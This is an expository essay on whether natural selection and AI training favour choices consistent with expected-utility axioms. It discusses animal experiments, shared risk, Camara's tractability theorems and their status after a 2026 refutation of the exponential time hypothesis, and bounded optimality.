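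There is some direct evidence that animals have utilities of this kind. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz, who offered two monkeys choices between guaranteed amounts of juice and gambles between two equally likely amounts. The experimenters derived a utility function for each monkey from its choices and used it to predict its choices between other gambles and guaranteed amounts. They also found that unexpected juice made dopamine-producing neurons fire at rates that closely followed the utility function. This is a favourable case, however, because the monkeys were choosing amounts of a single good and did not have to weigh one kind of benefit against another.

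### When individuals share their luck

The derivation of expected utility assumes that each individual's luck is independent. This assumption matters in a choice between a gamble that gives one or three offspring with equal probability and a safe option that gives 1.9 on average.

If each gambler's outcome is independent, about half have one offspring and half have three, so their numbers double each generation and they outgrow the safe type. But if the outcome depends on the weather, which is the same for everyone, all the gamblers have one offspring in a bad generation and three in a good one. Their numbers triple over one good and one bad generation, so they grow on average by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.73, per generation, and the safe type outgrows them.

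| Type | Growth per generation | Typical growth over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers with independent luck | 2 | about 1,049,000-fold |
| Safe type | 1.9 | about 376,000-fold |
| Gamblers with shared luck | 1.73 | about 59,000-fold |

The expected number of gamblers is the same whether or not they share their luck, but when they do, a few extremely lucky runs account for most of that average. The gamblers overtake the safe type only if at least 12 of 20 generations are good, which happens with a probability of about 25%. Over 100 generations they need at least 59 good ones, and the probability falls to about 4%.

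A general formula covers both cases. Let p(s) be the probability of a state of the environment, such as good or bad weather, and let r(s) be a type's average offspring in that state after individual luck has averaged out. In a large population, selection favours the type with the highest value of

Σ p(s) log r(s),

where the sum runs over all the states. For gamblers with independent luck, the averaging happens inside the logarithm and gives log 2. For gamblers with shared luck, it happens outside and gives half of log 1 plus half of log 3, which is the logarithm of 1.73.

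The two gambles look identical to the individual animal because each gives an even chance of one or three offspring, yet selection favours accepting one and refusing the other. A utility function that depends only on the animal's own offspring cannot produce both choices. Robson (1996) therefore concludes in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that selection in a changing environment does not lead to expected utility.

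The philosopher Samir Okasha goes further in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011). He argues that evolution has its closest link with non-expected utility theories, which economists developed partly to account for choices like those Allais described. Many of these theories weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities, and the evolutionary formula can take the same form. It gives extra weight to states in which the population does badly, because each additional offspring is then a larger share of the next generation.

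Okasha notes that if all risk were shared, animals could still choose optimally by maximizing expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of their number of offspring. The conflict with expected utility arises when animals face both shared and independent risks. In an example of Robson's, a shared gamble gives everyone nine offspring or everyone one, and an independent gamble gives each individual 8.5 or one, all with equal chances. An individual considering only its own prospects should take the shared gamble, which has the same chances and a better top prize. But the type that takes it grows threefold per generation, while the type that takes the independent gamble grows 4.75-fold. Selection therefore favours an option that is worse for the individual by any ordinary standard. Okasha points out that choosing such an option also violates the independence axiom.

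Shared risk can favour choosing at random, which biologists call bet-hedging. In the weather example, suppose each member of a type takes the gamble with probability 1/5 and the safe option otherwise. The type averages 1.72 offspring in bad generations and 2.12 in good ones, so it grows by a factor of about 1.91 per generation and slowly overtakes the purely safe type. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a random mixture of two options to both of them. A tester who repeatedly offered these animals the same choice would see their choices vary for no visible reason, although the randomness helps their type survive.

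The formula also violates the continuity axiom, which implies that a small enough chance of shared extinction should be acceptable in return for some gain. If a shared disaster leaves a type with no offspring, the type is gone, however well it did before. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the formula ranks any option with even a tiny chance of shared extinction below every option without one.

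### Can a different utility function restore the axioms?

Okasha discusses a reply by Philip Curry, who lets utility depend on an individual's number of offspring relative to the population average. With this change, an expected utility maximizer makes the choices that selection favours.

In the weather example, the best mixture has about 19% of individuals gambling, and a population that follows it averages about 1.73 offspring in bad generations and 2.11 in good ones. An individual that plays safe has 1.1 times the population average in bad generations and 0.9 times in good ones, while a gambler has 0.58 times and 1.42 times. Each option's relative number of offspring averages exactly 1 across the two states, so an individual that cares about this number is indifferent between the options and has no reason to depart from the mixture.

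As with regret in the Allais choices, the preferences become consistent once the observer describes the outcomes differently. Okasha accepts the mathematics but doubts that selection could produce such animals, because they would have to keep track of how many offspring others have. Selection may more easily produce animals that care about their own offspring or about food and sex, and these animals would sometimes violate expected utility. He adds that nobody has yet shown that the particular violations psychologists find in people arose this way.

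The importance of shared risk also depends on how a population reproduces. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which births happen continuously and age affects neither fertility nor mortality. In that model, shared and independent risks have the same effect on long-run growth. Their effects usually differ when age influences fertility or mortality, for instance because animals must mature before they can breed.

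An experiment by Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested whether people are more cautious about risks they share with others. Each participant stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. If the laser missed the stack, the participant earned money for each box, and if it hit, they earned nothing. Participants stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone, while someone indifferent to risk would have stacked 25. They took less risk when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even if those people had chosen their own stacks. This extra caution was about as large as the usual difference in risk-taking between men and women, and it disappeared when the others tended to win if the participant lost. The results fit Robson's theory, but a dislike of shared losses could also have cultural causes.

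### Inconsistent choices in animals

The best-known animal experiments test the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, describes one that she and two colleagues ran with wild rufous hummingbirds. The birds first chose between two artificial flowers that held about the same amount of sugar, one with 20 microlitres of 40% sugar nectar and the other with 40 microlitres of 20% sugar nectar. The experimenters then added a third, poorer flower.

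One of the added flowers held 10 microlitres at 30%, which made it worse than the concentrated flower in both volume and concentration. With this flower present, the birds chose the concentrated flower for a larger share of all their choices than before. The other added flower held 30 microlitres at 10%, worse than the large flower in both respects, and it shifted the birds' relative preference towards the large flower. A bird that gave each flower a fixed value would not have changed its preference between the original two.

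Bateson suggests that the birds rank the flowers separately by volume and by concentration. When the 10-microlitre flower is added, the concentrated flower ranks first in concentration and second in volume, while the large flower ranks first in volume but last in concentration. The concentrated flower therefore has the better ranks overall. Adding the 30-microlitre flower has the opposite effect. Ranking this way saves the bird from calculating how much sugar it gets from each flower, but it makes the bird's choice depend on which other flowers are present.

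Another hummingbird study, by Andrew Hurly and Michael Oseen in 1999, found a more complete reversal. The birds chose among flowers with constant, moderately variable or highly variable nectar. They preferred the less variable flower when offered two types, but the moderately variable one when offered all three.

The evidence on transitivity is more mixed. Sharoni Shafir offered honeybees pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in volume of nectar. Bateson reports that some individual bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. Experiments with gray jays gave similar results. Veit, however, cites Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers, who argue that squirrel monkeys can choose transitively. Finding cycles in some bees is also weak evidence of how common cycles are in the species.

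*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* lists amoebas among the species that violate economists' rules, alongside starlings, hummingbirds and honeybees. The amoeba is a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman let it choose between foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its choices were transitive, but it favoured one of the foods more strongly when the researchers added an inferior third option. An organism can therefore satisfy one consistency condition and violate another without anything like deliberation.

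Researchers have found menu effects in mating as well as feeding. Bateson lists female green swordtails (a fish) and fiddler crabs among the animals whose choice of mate depended on the other options. Okasha reports that John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green found violations of the independence axiom for lotteries in rats, broadly similar to those in people, and suggests a common evolutionary origin. The similarity could also have arisen separately in each species, for example because both have difficulty judging small differences in probability.

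### How inconsistency can be compatible with fitness

Inconsistent choices are sometimes the best available. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* with a model of an animal choosing between foods that may appear or disappear. A simplified version has three foods and covers a period of 20 minutes.

| Food | Energy | Minutes needed to eat it | Availability after the first choice |
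|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | Gone |
| B | 8 | 5 | Still available |
| C | 18 | 10 | Gone |

A food that is absent at the start does not appear later. If the animal can choose between A and B, it should eat B four times, which yields 32 units of energy instead of 20. Between B and C, it should eat C and then B twice, which yields 34 units instead of 32. Between A and C, it should eat A, because C yields only 18 units and leaves nothing to eat. The best choices therefore form a cycle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Adding B to the choice between A and C also switches the animal's best choice from A to C.

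An animal that obeyed transitivity in this environment would get less energy, so natural selection would remove it. If it chose B over A and C over B, it would also have to choose C over A, and would lose two units of energy whenever only A and C were available.

The cycle disappears if the observer counts later meals as part of each option. Eating C and then B is a different outcome from eating C alone, and the animal always chooses the larger total. The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example about people, in which someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stay at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the second offer reveals something about the host. In both cases the available options give the chooser information, whereas the independence of irrelevant alternatives is appropriate only when they do not. A tester who overlooks this will mistake a sensible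 response to information for an unstable preference.

An animal's physical state can have a similar effect. Veit describes a model by Alasdair Houston and colleagues in which an animal must survive the winter by choosing among three ways of foraging. All three offer the same amount of food but differ in the chance of finding it and in the danger from predators. The strategy that gives the best chance of survival includes intransitive choices when the animal's energy reserves are neither high nor low. Like Okasha, Veit concludes that observers should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice in isolation.

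Hunger can also create apparent reversals in the laboratory. Animals, unlike people, can't be told what each option offers, so they have to learn by trying the options many times. If a poor third option is among them, the animal may eat less during the experiment and be hungrier when it chooses. In 2004 Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik tested this explanation on starlings. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices when it also changed their bodily state, but not when the experimenters removed the difference in state. Bateson accepts that such changes may explain some of the apparent irrationality in other studies, since animals in most of them make a long sequence of choices. The starling experiment does not show that hunger explains every case, or how much of the hummingbird result would remain under the same control.

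Imprecise perception can also cause animals to change their choices. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which an animal can only tell which side of certain cut-offs an option falls on, and has to guess between two options that no cut-off separates. With one cut-off, it makes the fewest mistakes if the cut-off lies at the median of the options it usually meets, and it then picks the worse option a quarter of the time. With nine well-placed cut-offs, it does so 5% of the time. If the environment becomes richer, the best cut-offs move upwards. With these, the animal is better at telling good options apart but worse at telling poor ones apart. An observer who combined its choices from before and after the change would find them inconsistent.

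Bateson points out that ranking options on each attribute is a simple rule that is fast and takes little brain processing, so selection may favour it as long as the benefits outweigh the occasional poor choice. Animals also seldom face the kind of choice most of these experiments create, with several options available at once and taking one meaning the loss of the others. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* extends this reasoning to environments that vary in space and time, where much behaviour that looks irrational in one setting may come from a rule that works well across the settings the animal usually encounters.

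Bateson acknowledges that behavioural ecologists assume, without testing, that animals ultimately maximize fitness. This assumption makes it too easy to explain almost any inconsistency by some hidden benefit. Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018) argue instead that selection does not guarantee optimal behaviour and that constraints on animals make some breaches of rationality likely. An explanation is more credible if it predicts when the inconsistency will disappear, as the explanation based on hunger did for the starlings.

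### How far the comparison with training goes

Cooper, Robson and Okasha write about organisms, so applying their results to AI systems relies on an analogy. The analogy has a sound basis because natural selection and neural network training both change behaviour through many small steps that tend to raise some measure of success, and neither requires the resulting system to understand that measure.

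Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, contrasts selection, which climbs towards the nearest peak by small improvements, with the economist's ideal chooser, who compares all the options and picks the best. Like selection, training a neural network proceeds by local improvements, so it may settle on rules that usually work well together but contradict one another in unusual cases.

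Selection changes how common different types are in a population through differences in reproduction, whereas standard training adjusts the internal numbers of a single network by calculating which changes would improve its score. The network has no offspring, and its score need not compound from one step to the next as a population does. Competition between finished models is closer to selection, because developers and customers keep some models and abandon others. But they may choose a model for its price or writing style, which it can have without consistent preferences.

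A language model learning to predict human text scores better when it reproduces what people write, including their inconsistencies. If most people in its training data make the Allais choices, a model that predicts those choices scores better than one that corrects them. This stage of training therefore does not generally reward consistency, and it may teach the model to be inconsistent in the ways people are.

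The analogy fits reinforcement learning better. A common method raises a system's average reward over many separate attempts, which resembles the growth of a population whose members have independent luck. If the reward depends only on the outcome and training finds the best possible behaviour, the system will choose among gambles by their expected reward, and its choices will satisfy all four axioms. Real training meets these conditions only in part, and only for the kinds of choices that it includes. Robson's result about optimal rules is a warning because it requires success under every distribution of payoffs, not just those that happened to come up.

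A trained system's preferences may not be about reward. Evolution produced animals that want food and sex rather than descendants, and training may likewise produce systems that pursue things that accompanied high reward during training. Such a system could be perfectly consistent about its own goals and still seem erratic to an observer who measured its choices by reward.

Artificial agents can also share risk, though more in deployment than in training. Thousands of copies of one model may make the same choice in the same circumstances, so a bad outcome can affect all of them at once. Suppose a company reinvests what its copies earn. Its wealth then grows like a population whose members share the same luck, and companies whose models avoid correlated gambles should do better in the long run than companies whose models maximize average earnings. Competition between companies could therefore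 favour models that refuse a gamble when every copy faces it together but accept the same gamble when each copy's luck is separate. A tester who described only the odds facing a single copy would record a contradiction, because those odds are the same in both cases.

The analogy between evolution and training supports some axioms better than others. It supports transitivity best, when training repeatedly scores choices among the same options and an option's value does not depend on what else is available. It supports independence when training averages over separate attempts, but less so when losses are shared and gains compound. Its support for continuity is also weaker if a shared failure could put an end to the model or the company.

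The case for completeness is poor because selection and training act on what a system does, and a system can do something in every situation without ranking all its options. If two options lead to equal scores, or if training never includes them, nothing pushes the system to rank them or to be indifferent between them. The independence of irrelevant alternatives may have the least support. Hummingbirds violate it by using simple ranking rules, and the set of options can be informative to a language model, as it is to a foraging animal. For example, a user who asks for help choosing between two laptops and then adds a much cheaper one reveals something about their budget.

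If the analogy holds, a system should choose most consistently in tasks where training has often rewarded success and punished waste, such as managing a budget in a game with a fixed score. It should be less consistent about matters that training never scored or that the system learned only by imitating people, such as how many hours of one person's pain would be as bad as another person's broken leg.

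## What limits on computation do to consistency

Even if selection or training favours consistent choosers, a system may not have enough computing power to choose consistently. Economists have proved one result that suggests consistency takes little computation and others that suggest it takes a lot. These results all use a definition from computer science, which calls a choice rule tractable if some algorithm can carry it out in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This definition is generous, because a rule that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for a description of n characters counts as tractable, even though no computer could apply it to a description of ten characters.

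### Purchases under a budget

Finding the best basket of goods for a given budget is computationally hard in general. If goods come in whole units, the task includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such problem in polynomial time. A shopper with limited time may still be able to behave like a utility maximizer, however.

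In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if some utility function fits a finite record of purchases, with the prices and budget for each, then so does one that is easy to maximize. It can be maximized in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many prices and quantities there are but not on how large they are.

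Suppose a shopper has bought 500 different baskets without violating GARP. An economist can then rank these baskets so that each ranks at least as high as any of the others the shopper could have afforded instead. A crude utility function gives any basket the rank of the best listed basket it contains. To maximize this function under a new budget, the shopper only has to price the 500 listed baskets and buy the highest-ranked one they can afford. The shopper's real goal may be far more complicated, but the economist could not tell from the 500 purchases.

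The 2011 version of *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* stresses that consumer theory only requires people to behave as if they were solving an optimization problem. Behaving that way can be easier than solving the problem. The difficulty of shopping well therefore does not excuse an artificial purchasing agent's contradictory purchases. An agent that followed a ranked list from the start would be consistent, though it might shop badly.

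### Many risky decisions at once

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion about agents that make many risky choices together. In his model, an agent makes n decisions, such as whether to invest in each of n companies. For each one, it chooses from a short list of lotteries, and the outcome is n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each decision.

The agent may combine the options in any way, so n decisions with two options each give 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty decisions give about a billion combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The menu lists only two lotteries per decision, or 600 for 300 decisions, so the time needed to compare every combination grows exponentially with the length of the menu.

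Camara counts choices as rational if they maximize expected utility for some continuous utility function of the whole list of outcomes. Choices are symmetric if relabelling the decisions makes no difference, as with an investor who does not care which company a dollar comes from. His Theorem 1 assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. On this assumption, an agent whose choices are rational, tractable and symmetric must have an additively separable utility function, which is one of the form

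u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with such a function can make each decision without considering the others. For 30 decisions with two options each, it evaluates 60 lotteries instead of a billion combinations. Economists use the term choice bracketing for deciding parts of a large problem separately, as if they did not affect one another.

People also bracket their choices, deciding each one separately, and sometimes lose money as a result. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and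 a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose.

As with the Allais choices, whether these choices count as consistent depends on how the outcomes are described. An additively separable utility function fits their choices if the observer records the result of each one separately, but if the observer records only their total winnings, they chose a plainly worse lottery.

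If an investor cares only about total income, the additive separability in Theorem 1 forces utility to be a linear function of that total, so the investor must be indifferent to risk. If P ≠ NP, a risk-averse investor with limited computing power will therefore fail to maximize expected utility on at least some menus.

Camara illustrates the loss from bracketing with a person who can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil. The person chooses whether each of two fruits, say an apple and a pear, arrives on heads or on tails of a single coin toss. Utility is the larger of the two quantities, max(x₁, x₂).

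Picking heads for the apple and tails for the pear guarantees one fruit, so the expected utility is 1. Picking heads for both gives two fruits on heads, one of which spoils, and nothing on tails, so the expected utility is 0.5. Someone who considers each fruit separately sees a 50% chance either way and may end up with the worse combination. The mistake becomes certain if fruit that arrives on tails is 1% smaller. Someone who decides separately then always picks heads twice and gets an expected utility of 0.5, while picking heads for one fruit and tails for the other yields 0.995.

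The loss arises because the person ignores how the two lotteries move together. If the risks are independent, separate decisions can be harmless even without additive separability. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) cites a result by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that bracketing causes no loss under constant absolute risk aversion, where an agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on its wealth. Such an agent has a utility of −e^(−aW), where W is its total income and a is positive. When the risks are independent, the expected value of e^(−aW) is a product with one factor for each decision, so the agent can minimize each factor separately. Camara's menus also include correlated risks, for which the same utility function is intractable if P ≠ NP.

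### How exact choice would solve a hard logic problem

Camara proves Theorem 1 by showing how to use an exact expected utility maximizer to solve MAX 2-SAT. In this problem, someone receives a list of clauses, such as "a or b" and "b or not c", and must decide which variables are true to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Michael Garey and two colleagues proved in 1976 that no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem unless P = NP.

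The simplest case of the proof uses the fruit-eater's utility function, the largest of the components. The method is to turn each variable into a decision between two lotteries, one for "true" and one for "false". Chance picks one of the clauses, each with the same probability. A lottery pays 1 if setting its variable that way satisfies the chosen clause, and 0 otherwise. For example, four clauses about three variables produce these payoffs:

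| Lottery | a or b | a or c | b or not c | not a or not b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent picks one lottery for each variable, and its utility is the largest of the three payoffs, which is 1 if at least one of its picks satisfies the chosen clause. Its expected utility is therefore the fraction of clauses that its picks satisfy, so the best combination of lotteries gives the assignment of truth values that satisfies the most clauses.

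An agent that decides each variable separately would make both a and b true, because each of those lotteries pays half the time and its alternative only a quarter of the time. But that leaves the last clause unsatisfied, so expected utility is 3/4. Making a true and b and c false satisfies all four clauses. With three variables, anyone can find this assignment by checking eight combinations, but with 300 variables there are far too many to check.

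A computer can quickly turn any list of clauses into such a menu and turn the agent's choice back into truth values. If the agent always found the best combination in polynomial time, the whole procedure would solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

Other utility functions need a more careful translation. With (x₁ + x₂ + …)², the same lotteries would earn 4 from a clause satisfied by two picks and 1 from a clause satisfied by one, although MAX 2-SAT counts both clauses equally. Camara splits each clause into three equally likely cases and sets the payoff in one of them at √(2/3), so that every satisfied clause contributes 14/9 on average and every unsatisfied one 2/3. He proves that for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable, some translation works, using either MAX 2-SAT or the related problem of satisfying as few clauses as possible.

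In a later summary, *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara addresses the common objection that people are not Turing machines, the abstract computers on which complexity theory rests. He replies that if someone could make these choices anyway, we could use their choices to solve problems that appear to be fundamentally hard. The objection hardly applies to artificial agents, which run on computers.

The other objection is that complexity theory focuses on the worst case. Suppose an algorithm finds the best option within a minute for 99% of menus but needs a year for the rest. An agent could give up after a minute and pick a worse option from those hard menus. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but it is not expected utility maximization, which requires the best choice from every menu. A tester could ask such an agent thousands of ordinary questions without finding a contradiction, because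 the contradictions involve rare menus that are hard to solve.

### When consistency costs the agent

An agent with limited computing power can satisfy the axioms by adopting a utility function that is simple enough to maximize. But the agent may already have a goal that is not simple, such as a cautious user's financial security. Camara distinguishes this goal, which he calls the objective, from the utility function an observer would infer from the agent's choices. His Theorem 4 concerns three properties that a choice rule might have:

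- It is tractable.
- It satisfies the expected utility axioms.
- It guarantees some fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however many decisions there are.

For many objectives, a rule can have any two of these properties but not all three. Camara calls this the choice trilemma.

The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, even one given advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. This conjecture, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. It places no limit on the computation used to prepare the advice beforehand. Camara compares an algorithm with advice to a brain that evolved to handle menus up to a certain size. A trained neural network is similar, because developers use a great deal of computation in advance and the network then faces menus it has not seen. The theorem therefore also covers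 systems whose training found very good shortcuts, as long as the systems are not enormous.

Suppose an agent's objective is the square root of its total income, and it faces 100 decisions. A number from 1 to 102 is drawn at random. For each decision, the agent can take a separate bet, which pays 1 if the draw is a number assigned only to that decision, or a shared bet, which pays 1 if the draw is 101 or 102. An agent with an additively separable utility function that values income always takes the shared bet, because it wins on two numbers instead of one. But all its bets win or lose together. It has a 2/102 chance of receiving 100, whose square root is 10, so its expected payoff is about 0.2. Taking the separate bet every time would yield about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, the consistent agent's expected payoff is about 2% of what separate bets would yield.

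A simple greedy rule does much better. It makes each decision in order, as if all later ones will pay nothing. It takes the shared bet first. A second shared bet would then raise the square root from 1 to 1.41 on two numbers, while a separate bet would raise it from 0 to 1 on one number. The separate bet adds more, so the rule takes the separate bet in all 99 remaining decisions. The expected payoff is about 0.99, the best possible.

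Camara proves that this rule secures at least half of the best payoff whenever the objective never falls as the outcomes rise and has diminishing returns. But no continuous utility function fits the rule's choices, because the rule gives absolute priority to earlier decisions. It accepts any loss in later decisions for the smallest gain in the first, which violates the continuity axiom. Dropping that axiom would not make every good rule consistent. For example, Camara describes a rule for the fruit-eater's objective that chooses partly at random and secures about 63% of the best payoff.

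An agent can also combine two rules. It works out what a tractable rule that satisfies the axioms would choose and what the greedy rule would choose, then takes whichever choice is better for its objective. It does at least as well as the consistent rule on every menu, and better on some. But an observer will find its choices inconsistent, because the ranking behind them varies with the menu.

Here, unlike in a money pump, insisting on consistency makes the agent worse off by its own standards. The theorem concerns the worst menus, so the size of the loss depends on which menus the agent faces. An agent whose decisions seldom affect one another would lose little by bracketing them, that is, by making each one separately.

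### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Theorem 1 covers only symmetric utility functions, but most agents care which decision an outcome comes from. Camara gives the example of someone choosing where to live and what to buy. The value of snow boots depends on the city, but not on whether the person also buys a hammock. The person can therefore work out the best purchases for each city and then pick the best city. With ten cities and 100 products to buy or leave, this takes about 2,000 evaluations. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

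His Theorems 2 and 3 are about how many connections between decisions an agent can handle. The decisions can be drawn as dots, with a line between any two that the utility function does not treat separately. Deleting dots and merging linked ones can produce drawings in which every dot is linked to every other, and the Hadwiger number is the number of dots in the largest of these. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

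An agent with suitable advice can tractably maximize the expected value of any Hadwiger separable function that is itself easy to compute (Theorem 3). No agent can do this for any other function if a non-uniform version of the exponential time hypothesis holds (Theorem 2). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list of three-part clauses. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the original version in 1999, hypothesized that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In Camara's version, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time even with advice of polynomial length.

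Both versions of the hypothesis are false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The algorithm uses no advice, so it refutes Camara's version as well as the original.

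Theorem 2 is still valid as an implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives a reason to believe its conclusion. Camara's Corollary 1 still supports part of that conclusion. It shows that if the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some power of n, such as the square root of n, then a tractable maximizer could solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time with advice. This would contradict the conjecture that NP ⊄ P/poly, which remains open. The conclusion is now unsupported where the Hadwiger number grows faster than log n but more slowly than any power of n.

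Nobody has shown that utility functions in this range are tractable either. Suppose the Hadwiger number grows like the square of log n. By Camara's argument, an agent that tractably maximized such a function could solve MAX 2-SAT with v variables in about 2 to a multiple of √v steps. This is far faster than the new algorithms, whose exponents grow only slightly more slowly than v. A weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT could therefore restore a looser version of Theorem 2, with a power of log n as the limit.

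| Result | What it says | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Rational, tractable and symmetric choice requires additive separability. | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Theorem 2 | Rational and tractable choice requires Hadwiger separability. | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | False |
| Theorem 3 | Hadwiger separability makes rational choice tractable, with advice. | None | Not applicable |
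| Theorem 4 | For many objectives, no rule is tractable, rational and close to optimal. | NP ⊄ P/poly | Open |

The proof of Theorem 4 needs a small repair. Camara's printed proof uses Theorem 2 to find a large group of decisions that the agent treats separately, and then builds a menu like the one with 102 numbers. Corollary 1 can replace Theorem 2 here. If NP ⊄ P/poly, a tractable agent's Hadwiger number cannot grow as fast as even a small power of n, such as n^0.1, so the group still contains roughly n^0.9 decisions for some arbitrarily large n. The guaranteed fraction of the best payoff still falls towards zero, although the proof no longer shows that it falls as quickly. The current public version of the paper is from November 2021, and Camara's website lists it as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so he may still replace Theorem 2.

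The refutation also raises the question of how far to trust the remaining conjectures. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists, 88% of respondents believed that P ≠ NP, but many had also believed the exponential time hypothesis. There is some reason to treat the two differently. The Computational Complexity blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes an argument that a fast algorithm for satisfiability problems would produce fast algorithms for everything in NP. The blogger finds this a more persuasive reason to believe P ≠ NP than the long record of failed attempts. The October algorithms have no such broad effect. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

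The refutation makes no difference to what any existing agent can compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Camara's theorems are also about growth rates, so they do not show that an agent will struggle with 20 decisions. A computer can check all the million or so combinations in moments.

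### Why the favourable and unfavourable results are compatible

Echenique and colleagues start from a finite record of purchases. Many utility functions fit any such record, and the researchers need only one that is easy to maximize. Camara starts from a rule that covers every possible menu, including every choice between two lotteries. Those choices determine the utility function except for its zero and unit, so nobody can replace a function that is hard to maximize with an easier one.

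Camara observes that tractability does not limit what an agent chooses from any one menu. A programmer can store the best answer for that menu, or for each menu in any finite set. The agent would then pass every test built from the stored menus, and the theorems would apply only to its choices from other menus.

A consistent record of purchases does not show that an agent is pursuing the complicated goal its owner gave it, because a much simpler goal may fit the same record. But a tester can use the theorems to rule out a lack of computing power as the explanation for an agent's contradictions, by offering it small, plainly described menus. Camara notes that expected utility maximization is easy on menus of two or three complete lotteries, even for utility functions that are not separable. The agent can evaluate each lottery and take the best, as long as the utility of a single outcome is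 easy to compute.

The description has to be plain because even a choice between two options can require solving a hard computational problem. In one of Camara's examples, an investor is deciding whether to buy a share in a group of trucking companies whose profits are high only if a route of a certain length visits all their customers. To value the share correctly, the investor would have to solve a travelling salesman problem.

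Testing an agent only on small menus can hide inconsistency. If an agent weighs pairs of lotteries exactly but uses the greedy rule for 100 decisions at once, its choices between pairs will look consistent but will contradict its choices in the larger problem. A tester who uses only pairs would not learn how the agent handles large problems, which may be the ones its users care about.

### Two standards for limited agents

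If good choices on large problems must sometimes violate the axioms, a limited agent needs a different standard. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They judge the agent's program instead of its individual choices. For a given machine, range of environments and utility function, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the machine achieves higher expected utility in those environments.

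Bounded optimality takes thinking time into account, so a program that works out the perfect move too late scores worse than one that makes a decent move in time. If a machine can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard, even though none of them may be able to choose perfectly. Because finding the best program is usually hopeless, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments.

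Bounded optimality handles Camara's examples sensibly. The algorithm that gives up after a minute could be bounded optimal if hard menus are rare, because V is an average over environments, not a worst-case guarantee. A program that uses the greedy rule could also be bounded optimal, even though its choices violate continuity.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a second standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), for agents that face one decision after another and learn from the results. Suppose an agent can take either 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a certain remote digit of π is even. The choice is repeated each round with a more remote digit. Classical theory assumes the agent knows all mathematical facts, so the agent should value each ticket at $1 or nothing. A real agent cannot compute the digits in time and does better to value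 each ticket at about 50 cents.

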